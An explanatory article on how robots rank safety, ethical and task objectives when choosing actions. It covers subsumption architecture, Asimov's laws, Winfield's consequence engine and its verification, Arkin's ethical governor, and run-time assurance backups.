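# How robots rank safety, ethics and tasks when choosing an action, and why the ranking is hard to get right

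## How a robot chooses its next action, and what it means to rank its objectives

Action selection is the step in which a robot picks its next action. A driverless car does this when it brakes for a cyclist instead of changing lane. Most robots have several objectives. They should avoid hurting anyone, stay intact and finish their job, and they may also have to follow rules about the treatment of people. When these objectives conflict, the robot needs a rule for choosing between them. Many designers rank them, so that finishing the job affects the choice only among equally safe actions.

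### From goals to motor commands

Robot software usually comes in layers. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical behaviour into machines, describes a standard arrangement in which the top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), the middle layer converts a goal into tasks ("pick up object"), and the bottom layer converts tasks into movements ("move arm up"). If a household robot's goal is to bring a cup of tea to someone in the living room, the middle layer breaks this into driving to the kitchen, grasping the cup, driving back and handing the cup over. Many times a second, the bottom layer works out how fast each wheel should turn and how tightly the gripper should close.

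The layers also differ in speed because, as Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a plan takes time to compute and the world may change before it is ready. Gat's top layer, the deliberator, runs slow searches such as route planning, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before a search finishes. The middle layer, the sequencer, selects the current behaviour, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. It keeps a record of past events but does no searching. The bottom layer, the controller, connects sensors to motors in a loop that must finish within a short, fixed time.

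A robot therefore selects actions in more than one place. The sequencer chooses among behaviours, and the controller chooses among speeds and headings. Designers can also add another stage. For example, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) examines a robot in which a simulator of consequences intercepts the ordinary action selection.

Because the layers run at different speeds, it matters which layer a designer puts a priority in. Gat describes Alfred, the only robot to complete the coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest. Alfred's bottom layer constantly checked a ranked list of safety conditions and acted only on the first that held. If the robot had hit something while moving forward, it backed up. If it had hit something while reversing, it stopped. It also stopped if an obstacle was very close, and slowed down if one was a little further off. It sped up only when none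 of these conditions held. Gat would have preferred to handle collisions in the sequencer, but Alfred detected them from the current in its motors. By then the drive mechanism was already under strain, so the response had to go into the fastest layer.

### Safety, ethics and the task

A safety objective concerns physical harm, first to people and also to the robot. An ethical objective concerns how a robot ought to treat people even when nobody gets hurt, such as keeping a confidence, respecting a refusal or telling the truth. A task objective concerns the job the robot has been given. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) separate safety from ethics when they write that intelligent robots should be "more than safe" and arguably also explicitly ethical.

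In practice, safety, ethics and tasks overlap considerably. Nallur describes a medical advice program that dealt with a patient who refuses a potentially life-saving antibiotic. Protecting the patient from the infection is a matter of safety, respecting the refusal is a matter of ethics, and giving out medicine is the task. The program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, on the grounds that a patient who does not foresee the consequences has not made a fully autonomous choice. The nurse could ignore the advice, and the program never went beyond a proof of concept. People may disagree with that advice, but a designer who ranks safety above ethics largely decides the case by classifying the infection as a safety matter and the refusal as an ethical one.

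It is also unclear what counts as harm. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reads Isaac Asimov's robot stories as exercises in engineering design and finds that harm in them can be psychological as well as physical. One robot can read minds and tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them. Honesty, which most people would call an ethical matter, becomes a safety matter in that story. Clarke also observes that in many situations in the stories, every action open to a robot carries some risk to a human. In one story, a robot knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. "Safety first" doesn't help a robot choose in such a case unless the robot has some measure of how much harm each action does.

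### Priority built into the wiring

Some early mobile robots had priorities but did not calculate harm. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, a control system of stacked layers that each add a behaviour to those below. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching objects, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore. Brooks built and debugged level 0 first, then added the next level on top without altering level 0.

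Each level consists of small modules that send messages to one another along connections that Brooks calls wires. A higher level takes over from a lower one by inhibition or suppression. Inhibition blocks a module's output for a set time, and any messages sent during that time are lost. Suppression replaces the usual message to a module's input with another one.

At level 0, a module named Runaway turns the robot away when the sonar detects something near. At level 1, the Wander module produces a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the Avoid module adjusts that heading to steer away from obstacles. Avoid's command then suppresses Runaway's and goes to the motors instead. The wandering layer therefore overrides the layer that prevents collisions, even though one might expect safety to rank highest. The robot still avoids collisions because Avoid also accounts for obstacles, and because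 a separate level 0 module can still halt the robot when something is directly ahead.

The ranking here depends entirely on which wire overrides which. This makes it fast, and it needs no central module to compare options. But it is also rigid, because a suppressing wire gives the same module precedence whenever the wire carries a signal. Brooks's own requirements for a mobile robot included that the importance of its goals should change with context. A robot inspecting a railway track, for example, should drop the inspection when a train approaches, but should still keep its balance while it gets off the rails. Gat quotes two other roboticists, Hartley and Pipitone, who had worked with the architecture and found that calling one behaviour "higher" than another was sometimes artificial, and that a low level should sometimes override the levels above it.

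### Ordering, sum and constraint

A robot that can predict the results of its actions can compare those results directly, but its designer must choose a rule for comparing them. For example, a toddler might be sitting in the hall when the household robot returns with the tea. Option A is to wait until the child moves, which takes 9 minutes and does no harm. Option B is to squeeze past, which takes 2 minutes but lightly bumps the child, for a harm score of 1.

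A lexicographic ordering compares options on the first-ranked objective and consults the next only if they tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If *h(a)* is the harm that action *a* does and *c(a)* is its task cost, the robot finds the lowest *h* that any available action achieves, discards every action with a higher *h*, and takes the remaining action with the lowest *c*. With more objectives, it continues down the list in the same way. Harm has rank 1 here, the highest, so the robot chooses A without considering the minutes.

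A weighted sum gives each option a single score, *w* × *h(a)* + *c(a)*, and the robot takes the option with the lowest score. The weight *w* is an exchange rate, so if *w* is 5, one light bump counts as much as five minutes of delay.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, harm first | harm 0 | harm 1 | A |
| Sum, harm weighted 5 | 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 | B |
| Sum, harm weighted 10 | 9 | 10 + 2 = 12 | A |
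| Sum, harm weighted 10, A's cost raised to 20 | 20 | 10 + 2 = 12 | B |
| Ordering, A's cost raised to 20 | harm 0 | harm 1 | A |

With the weighted sum, the robot chooses A only while the weight exceeds the difference in task cost, which is 7 at first and 18 once the wait grows to 20 minutes. A weight that protects the child during a short wait can therefore fail during a longer one, unless the designer knows the longest possible delay and sets the weight above the cost difference it produces.

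A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet. According to Nallur, constraints specify what must not happen, and they are attractive because a robot that satisfies them is certain never to enter the forbidden state. The constraint "harm must be 0" leaves only A, the same result as the ordering. But suppose the child is toppling towards the robot, and the only two movements still open do harm of 1 and 3. The constraint rules out both, so the designer has to specify separately what the robot does then. The ordering still selects the movement with harm 1. Loosening the constraint to "harm must not exceed 1" would permit that movement too, but in the hall it would permit both A and B, and the robot would then choose B for its lower task cost.

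Under this ordering, no amount of convenience can justify an injury, and nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay would justify a bruise. But the ordering also rules out trade-offs when the harm is trivial. A robot that follows it strictly will wait all day to spare someone a bump too slight to feel, and if every movement carries a little risk, the least harmful option may be to stay still.

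### Asimov's laws and "Runaround"

The best-known ranking of a robot's objectives is the Three Laws of Robotics, from the short story *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. As written, the laws form a lexicographic ordering, with human safety first, obedience second and self-preservation third.

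In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. When Speedy doesn't return, the men find it circling the pool. Powell works out that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a strength that varies with the circumstances. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law's potential is weak. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. Carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, is seeping out near the pool, so the Third Law's potential grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance the two potentials are equal, and Speedy keeps circling the pool at that distance.

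Under a strict ordering there would be no such line, because obedience would outrank self-preservation at every distance and Speedy would have gone straight to the pool. The potentials behave more like the terms of a weighted sum, in which enough danger can outweigh an order. The makers had a sensible reason for this, because a strict ordering would let any casual command send a machine as costly as a battleship to its destruction. The men try to fix the balance by changing one side of it, but this fails. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy backs away but returns as the gas clears. Powell then uses the First Law. He walks out into sunlight that would kill him within minutes, and Speedy breaks off and carries him to shade, so the ranking holds at least for the First Law.

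Clarke classes Speedy's trouble as a case of Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. He also concludes that the laws in Asimov's fiction are not absolute, because their force varies with the robot's programming and instructions. Real robots can have both problems. Brooks's robot stalled when a sonar error placed its goal behind a wall. Its Avoid module treated each sonar echo as a repelling force that weakens with the square of the distance, and added these forces to the pull of the goal. The push and the pull nearly cancelled out, so Avoid issued no heading, and the robot sat still until another module detected that it was idle and began searching for a new route. Nallur warns that a small coding error could reverse the priorities of another real robot, whose builders coded Asimov's laws as penalties of descending size.

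Another, simpler cause of Speedy's difficulty was that Donovan had told him they needed selenium and where to get it, but not that two men would die without it. The First Law, by far the strongest of the three, therefore had no effect until Powell put himself in obvious danger. In the example of the child in the hall, the harm scores were given. The ranking takes one sentence to state, but it is hard to build into a working robot, which has to estimate those scores from imperfect sensors, for actions it has not yet taken, while the child keeps moving.

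## The consequence engine and its safety and ethics rule

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot's control system that predicts what each possible action would do to the robot and to people, so the robot can estimate an action's harm before taking it. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine and a safety/ethical logic, a rule that ranks the predicted outcomes and lets the acceptable actions through. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) traces the idea to an everyday case. Someone who sees a pedestrian about to walk into a hole in the pavement will probably step in, which requires predicting what would happen if they didn't.

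### One pass through the engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. At the start of each pass, a tracker supplies the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby. The engine loads these into the simulator, then simulates the robot taking each possible next action, one at a time, while the people nearby keep moving.

An action evaluator then gives each simulated result two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision, which is unsafe but probably low-risk, might score 4. Once the engine has tested every action, the safety/ethical logic compares the scores and passes the result to the controller's action selection. The evaluator deals only with physical consequences, so a designer can change the ranking without modifying the simulator.

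Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes the engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and leaves the controller to pick from the rest. Like a veto layer, the engine blocks proposed actions but does not propose any.

### The rule applied to four actions

Winfield and his co-authors illustrate the rule with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions.

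| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

The rule has two branches:

- IF the person is equally safe whatever the robot does,
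- THEN pass on the actions that are safe for the robot;
- ELSE pass on the action or actions with the lowest danger to the person.

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the ELSE branch applies and the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest score. It accepts a danger of 4 to itself although two other actions would put it in no danger. Without the person, the THEN branch would apply and the robot could do anything except go straight ahead, since "ahead right" is dangerous only because the robot would collide with her.

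In his 2025 talk, Winfield says the robot chooses the action with the lowest combined score. The combined scores here are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so adding the columns also selects "ahead right". But the two methods would give different results if the collision damaged the robot more, with a score of 7 instead of 4. The combined score for "ahead right" would rise to 11, and a robot that minimised the sum would let the person fall. The written rule uses only the person's column, so the robot would still intercept her.

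The IF condition also holds when the person is in equally grave danger whatever the robot does. If all four of her scores were 10, the robot would protect itself, which is sensible because it can't help her. The rule is less complete when several actions tie for the lowest danger to the person. It keeps all of them without comparing the danger to the robot, whereas a full lexicographic ordering would use that danger to choose among them.

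Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule closely matches Asimov's First Law. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but it will risk a collision when doing nothing would lead to something worse. They don't claim that an ethicist would call such a robot ethical, and the word has a narrow meaning here, since the rule only ranks the person's safety above the robot's. Simulation is good at predicting collisions and falls, but Dennis and Fisher (2018) observe in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is not effective for establishing risks to a person's free will and is unlikely to be enough for judging privacy within a family. The table therefore leaves out keeping a confidence and respecting a refusal.

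### Thirty actions every half second

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The arena measured 220 cm by 180 cm and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. A's software had the hole's position, but H could not detect the hole. H did have infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way and making it swerve. Winfield later explained that the "collision" that scores 4 in the table was really this obstacle avoidance.

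A also relied on an external motion-tracking system for everyone's position. Its simulator ran on a laptop connected by WiFi because the e-puck's own processor wasn't powerful enough.

The engine started a new pass every 0.5 seconds. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each pass could cover about 300 seconds of simulated movement. The team chose to simulate each action for 10 seconds, which allowed about 30 actions per pass. In 10 seconds, H could travel 0.7 m and A at most 1 m. Simulating 20 seconds on the same computer would have halved the number of actions to 15.

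To fit this budget, the team defined an action as moving to one of 30 points, arranged in a 6 by 5 grid over one square metre around the hole and the goal. Some of the points lay inside the hole. The simulator assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Real e-pucks don't travel perfectly straight, but each pass started again from the tracked positions, so the prediction error shrank as A approached H.

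### Three trials and a dilemma

In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. A avoided the hole in every run. In the second trial H headed for the hole, and A rescued it every time. A set off on its usual route, turned aside when the simulation showed H falling in, made H swerve away, and then continued to its goal.

The third trial added another stand-in for a human, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that robot A rescued one of them in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. A had enough time to reach one of them, but it saved neither in 42% of runs.

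The videos showed why. A would start towards one robot, detect almost immediately that the other was also in danger, and turn towards that one instead. The engine made a new choice every half second and kept no record of the previous one. The two rescues were almost equally good, so a small movement by any of the robots could reverse the decision, and each reversal used up time.

Most of the successes came from chance. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one robot before the other, and A was already on its way. After the first rescue, the situation resembled the second trial, and in three runs there was still time to save the other robot. Restarting from fresh positions had corrected the prediction errors in the second trial, and in the third it also allowed A to keep changing course.

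A strict ordering would have freed Asimov's Speedy from his circle, but it doesn't resolve this kind of conflict. H and H2 both have rank 1, so putting people above robots doesn't rank either of them over the other.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for deciding which of the two robots to save, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair reason for not deciding whom to save, but a weaker one for letting the rescuing robot change its choice every half second, since saving either robot is better than saving neither. Vanderelst and Winfield's later robot had some resistance to switching because it enforced its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 above the next best.

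### Weights in place of ranks

Because the e-puck had 30 actions to score in every pass, Winfield and colleagues used a formula instead of running the two-branch rule on a table of scores. The formula combined potential functions, which assign a number to every point in the arena. One function drew A towards its goal. A second, stronger function applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and it favoured points close to that robot. The engine added the two to give each action a basic score, then adjusted that score for the predicted danger.

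*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes the result as a weighted sum of four terms: how close the action brings the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot, whether it endangers one of the humans, and how close it brings the robot to the humans. The robot took the action with the highest score. Dennis and Fisher report that the later robot by Vanderelst and Winfield also combined its measurements into a single score.

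The 2014 experiment therefore approximated the ranking with weights. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* reports that the team chose them so that the sum would behave like a ranking. As in the example of the child in the hall, such weights preserve the ranking only up to a certain task cost. This limit is manageable in the arena, where no two points are more than about 2.8 m apart. Distances in a hospital or a street are much longer, and the same weights might make a long detour count as worse than an injury. The first two trials are good evidence that simulation can guide a rescue in real time, but they did not test a strict ordering.

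### A filter that goes through the ranks in order

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* rebuilt the consequence engine with a real ordering. The designer supplies a list of types of actor in order of precedence, such as humans first and the robot second, and a severity score for each outcome. For an action *a* and a type of actor *k*, the harm is

*H*ₖ(*a*) is the sum of the severity scores of all outcomes that the simulator predicts for actors of type *k* if the robot does *a*.

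The filter applies a lexicographic ordering to these harms, one type of actor at a time, starting with all available actions. If *A*ₖ₋₁ is the set that remains after the earlier steps, then

*A*ₖ = the actions *a* in *A*ₖ₋₁ for which *H*ₖ(*a*) is lowest.

From the actions left at the end, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

In the example of the hole, the first step keeps only "ahead right". Without the person, none of the four actions harms a human, so the first step keeps them all. The second step discards only "ahead", which takes the robot into the hole, and the robot chooses among the other three by distance to the goal. The same procedure therefore reproduces both branches of the 2014 rule. It also breaks the ties that the 2014 rule left open. If two ways of intercepting the person were equally safe for her but had danger scores of 4 and 10 for the robot, the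 filter would keep the one with the score of 4.

The sum matters when more than one person is at risk. Suppose a robot has two possible actions, and the designer keeps the severity scores from 2014:

| Action | Outcomes for people | Harm to humans |
|---|---|---|
| X | Three people have a low-speed collision | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Y | One person falls into the hole | 10 |

The filter keeps action Y, so the robot lets one person die to keep three others from being bumped. On the 2014 scale, a 10 is fatal and a 4 is probably low-risk.

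The designers added the scores because an action can have several bad outcomes and they wanted to minimise the number of people harmed. This works when the harms are equally serious, because two falls score 20 and one fall scores 10. When the harms differ, adding the scores treats one fall as equal to two and a half collisions. In the 2014 example, the numbers only had to put safety, a collision and a fall in order for a single person, so any increasing numbers would have worked. The filter keeps a strict ranking between humans and robots, but within each rank it uses a weighted sum.

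A designer could set the score for a fall above 4 times the largest number of people who might be present, which means above 80 for 20 people. The designer could instead split the human rank in two, so that the robot minimises falls first and collisions second. But then no number of collisions could outweigh a fall, which is harder to defend if some of the collisions break bones.

The order of precedence has a similar problem, because any harm to a human outranks any harm to the robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* acknowledges that the language it describes cannot express an exception that would let a robot move slightly too close to someone to escape destruction.

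### Checking the filter on a grid

The team redesigned the experiment to allow formal verification, which means proving that a system has a stated property. They used a model checker, a program that tests the property in every state the system can reach. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the team replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column on one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

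The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that human. But it could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second human. A further probabilistic analysis found that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72%.

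The filter worked correctly in those cases. The problem was the robot's first move. Nobody was in danger yet, so the robot went to the safe square closest to its goal, which was in the far corner, and from there it could not reach the second human in time. The engine simulated only one action at a time and could not detect that a harmless move would make a later rescue impossible. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes the related criticism that consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes judging a robot's whole course of behaviour instead.

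The grid is much cruder than the arena, so the 72% is not an estimate of how the e-puck would perform. A second check avoided this weakness by removing the environment. The team gave the filter four abstract actions and had the checker test every possible combination of their outcomes. This proved that the filter selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action would do the same.

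### A layer that proposes its own rescues

The e-puck could consider a rescue only because its designers had made every point on the grid a possible action. Most environments would have far too many points to simulate. Checking only the actions that the controller proposes wouldn't solve the problem, because a controller built to deliver parcels may never propose stepping in front of someone. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore designed an ethical layer that generates rescue plans as well as checking the controller's proposals, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

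They tested the layer on two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which again stood in for the human. The arena contained two objects, A and B, one of them dangerous. The controller proposed walking to A or to B, and the layer simulated both. It assumed that the human was walking in a straight line to the object nearest to that line and didn't know which object was dangerous.

If both proposals left the person too close to danger, a planner added three more. The first was the earliest point on the person's path that the robot could reach in time, and the other two were spaced further along it. The layer simulated these as well, compared all five and sent the best to the part of the controller that moves the robot. It repeated this about once a second and logged its predictions and comparisons so that people could later reconstruct why the robot acted as it did.

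The earlier NAO robot had folded Asimov's laws into a single desirability score. Bremner and colleagues abandoned the score because people found it hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers give a model checker too many states to search. Instead, their program compares two tasks law by law:

1. It prefers the task that keeps the person further from danger.
2. If the tasks tie, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to the place where a human has ordered it to go.
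3. If they still tie, it prefers the one that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If they tie on all three, it prefers a shorter walk when the person is close to danger, because the robot might fall over, and otherwise a longer wait at the meeting point, because the prediction might be wrong.

Two measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict comparison the robot would choose almost every action by the first law alone. The program therefore treats two tasks as tied when both are "good enough", meaning that both pass a threshold. In most of the demonstrations, the threshold for the person's distance from danger was 1.5 m, so a task that leaves her 1.6 m away ties with one that leaves her 2.4 m away. If either task falls short of the threshold, the one that leaves her farther from danger wins, so 1.6 m beats 1.4 m, and 1.4 m beats 1.2 m.

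The thresholds were meant to stop small changes in the sensor readings from affecting the robot's behaviour too much. They do so only when both tasks are clearly good enough. Otherwise, a difference of one centimetre, such as between 1.49 m and 1.5 m, can still decide which task the robot chooses. The thresholds are also part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues note, for example, that a higher threshold for the robot's own distance from danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

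The team reported five demonstrations. In all of them, A was the dangerous object.

| Demonstration | What the person does | Where the robot is meant to go | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, without an order | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by order | Went to A |
| Saving the human | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Stopped the person, then went to B |
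| Saving the human and obeying | Walks towards A | A, by order | Stopped the person, then went to A |
| Saving the human, with the fourth comparison switched on | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Waited further along the path, stopped the person, then went to B |

The robot followed the order of the laws in every demonstration. In the third, the simulator misjudged the walking times, so the robot met the person from the side instead of on the path, but it still succeeded because it kept replanning. In the fifth, the preference for a longer wait made the interception cleaner but much closer to the dangerous object. The team had reduced the danger thresholds to 1 m for that demonstration so that the extra rule could work in a small arena.

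Bremner and colleagues reported one trial of each demonstration and described it as representative of several. They gave no success rates, so their results can't be compared with the 33 runs of 2014. None of the demonstrations included a second person in danger, the situation in which the e-puck had failed. The conditions also favoured the robot, which walked at about 4 cm per second while the stand-in for the human walked at about 2. In 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

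### What the proof covers

Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module to store information as explicit statements, which programmers call beliefs, such as "task 1 is available" or "the human is close to danger". They translated the module into a form that a model checker could search. They then replaced the rest of the robot and the world with a generator that supplied every possible combination of beliefs and comparison results.

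They checked one property for each law. Under the first law, the robot must never choose a task if another would keep the person significantly safer. Under the second, it may choose a task that takes it further from where it was ordered to go only if the alternative would put the person in more danger. Under the third, it may choose a task that is more dangerous to itself only if the alternative is worse under one of the first two laws.

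With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each property took under a minute to verify. With three tasks, the team gave up on verification after a week, partly because the generator also produced impossible combinations in which task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 was better than task 3, and task 3 was better than task 1. The module selects nothing when the rankings form such a cycle.

The team then assumed that the comparisons were transitive, meaning that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. They also ruled out cases in which two tasks each beat the other. With these assumptions, the checks finished in 64 to 76 hours on a model with about 1.7 million states. The assumptions are reasonable for comparisons based on measured distances, and the team supported them with informal proofs. The team considered three tasks sufficient for the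 checks because the planner generates three, but the robot compared five in the rescue demonstrations. The result for five therefore depends on an argument rather than an exhaustive search.

The proof shows that the robot's choice follows from its beliefs in the order the laws require, but not that those beliefs are true. If the tracker misplaced the dangerous object by two metres, or the person turned round halfway, the robot could walk to the wrong spot and still satisfy all three properties. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they can show a robot acts for "the right reasons" but not that it always does the right thing. The proof also covers a model of the Python program rather than the program itself, and it does not protect against later edits. Robohub's *the dark side of ethical robots* reports that changing a single line of code can make an ethical robot competitive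 or aggressive.

The proof also did not establish that Asimov's laws were the right ranking. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) say that the 2019 check did not test whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned. Asking those people to approve the rules may not be enough either, as Dennis and Fisher found with a smart-home program that had to respond to a fire at night. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The occupants needed the lights on to find their way out, so the program treated the lights as a bad effect used to achieve a good one and ruled out the evacuation.

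The designers had not foreseen this, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve the rules would have missed it too. They recommend also checking the rules against specific scenarios where people agree on the right answer. In one check, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing, with harm to people ranked as worst, followed by harm to animals, to the aircraft and to property. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available. A check like this can expose a bad ranking if somebody has thought of the scenario in which the ranking fails.

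## Layers that forbid actions, and what happens when nothing is permitted

A veto layer is the simplest way to put constraints above goals. The planner proposes actions, the layer removes any that break a rule, and the robot takes the remaining action that best serves its goal. If *A* is the set of proposed actions and *c(a)* is the task cost of action *a*, then

*P* = the actions *a* in *A* that break no rule,

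and the robot takes the action in *P* with the lowest *c(a)*. Each rule is a hard constraint, so the layer needs only a yes or a no for each one, whereas the rebuilt consequence engine had to add up severity scores. The drawback is that a veto layer cannot tell a minor breach from a grave one.

### The ethical governor

The best-known veto layer for ethics is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and blocks any lethal force that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a mission's orders about when a force may open fire. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits.

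The governor stores each rule as a record with fields for its type (prohibition or obligation), whether it is active, and its condition, written as a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the formula is "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". The laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term store.

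Whenever the controller proposes an action, the governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then tests the proposal in three steps:

1. If any active prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
2. If no active obligation calls for force, it also suppresses the attack.
3. Otherwise it takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that does the least damage to bystanders and buildings. If the damage is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it suppresses the attack.

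After the governor suppresses an attack, the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack so that the planner or a human commander can find an alternative.

The prohibitions are absolute, but the third step weighs collateral damage against military importance. The prototype accepted no collateral damage at the lowest of five levels of importance and even high damage at the highest. The obligations are weaker than their name suggests, because the governor acts only on attacks that the controller has proposed. An obligation can therefore remove a reason for suppressing an attack but cannot start one.

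Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose controller they had set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor suppressed the attack because of the ban on attacking cultural property. In the other, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position for releasing the weapon that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

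These two scenarios show that the logic runs as its designers intended, but not that a real aircraft could tell a funeral from a muster. The team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the work. According to the science and technology writer Hyman, Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that moral standards must also be enforced in elder care robots, robot nannies and other service robots. But the governor relies on inaction being harmless, which is true for few of those robots. When it suppresses an attack, the aircraft flies on without firing, which the designers could treat as harmless, but a care robot that suppresses an action may leave a patient lying on the floor.

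### Handing control to a backup

A moving robot also needs a new command within a fraction of a second of losing the old one. Run-time assurance supplies it by pairing the veto with a second controller. In the usual version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches an advanced, unverified controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when danger approaches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. Its example is Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

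*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula. If *x* is the robot's current state, then

- *u*(*x*) = the advanced controller's command, if the state predicted one time step later lies in the safe set;
- *u*(*x*) = the backup's command otherwise.

The guarantee depends on how the designer defines the safe set, which must contain only states from which the backup can still prevent harm. A state does not qualify just because no harm has happened yet. For example, suppose a delivery robot is moving towards a staircase at 2 m/s. It brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. It chooses a new command every 0.5 seconds and travels 1 m between commands at its current speed.

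| Distance to the stairs | Distance one step later | Veto only if the robot would fall in this step | Veto unless the robot could still stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 2.5 m | Continue | Continue |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m | Continue | Brake, and stop 0.5 m short |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Continue | Already braking |
| 0.5 m | Over the edge | Brake, too late | Already braking |

The robot in the grid experiment had a problem similar to the one in the third column. Its first move harmed nobody but made a later rescue impossible.

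The safe set of a complicated machine can be hard to work out in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an alternative in which the computer simulates the backup while the robot is running and keeps the most recent trajectory it found safe. The robot can return to that trajectory at any time, and nobody has to verify the backup beforehand.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares Simplex with three of its competitors. Mathematical safety filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs, and they can chatter. Systems that blend the two controllers' commands are hard to verify because control passes between them continuously. Methods that calculate which states the robot could reach also need a lot of computing. The comparison favours Simplex when time and computing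 power are short. Its drawback is that the robot abruptly drops its task whenever the backup takes over.

### The protective stop

On a factory floor, the backup is usually to stop the robot. The current edition of the main standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button, while a protective stop is automatic. According to OPC Foundation's *7.9.1 Overview*, the 2011 edition required every robot to have at least one protective stop that external protective devices could trigger. One such device is a light curtain, which detects anyone who steps through a beam.

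Robot makers are expected to rely on the automatic stop first. Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells users to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, "not as a safeguard".

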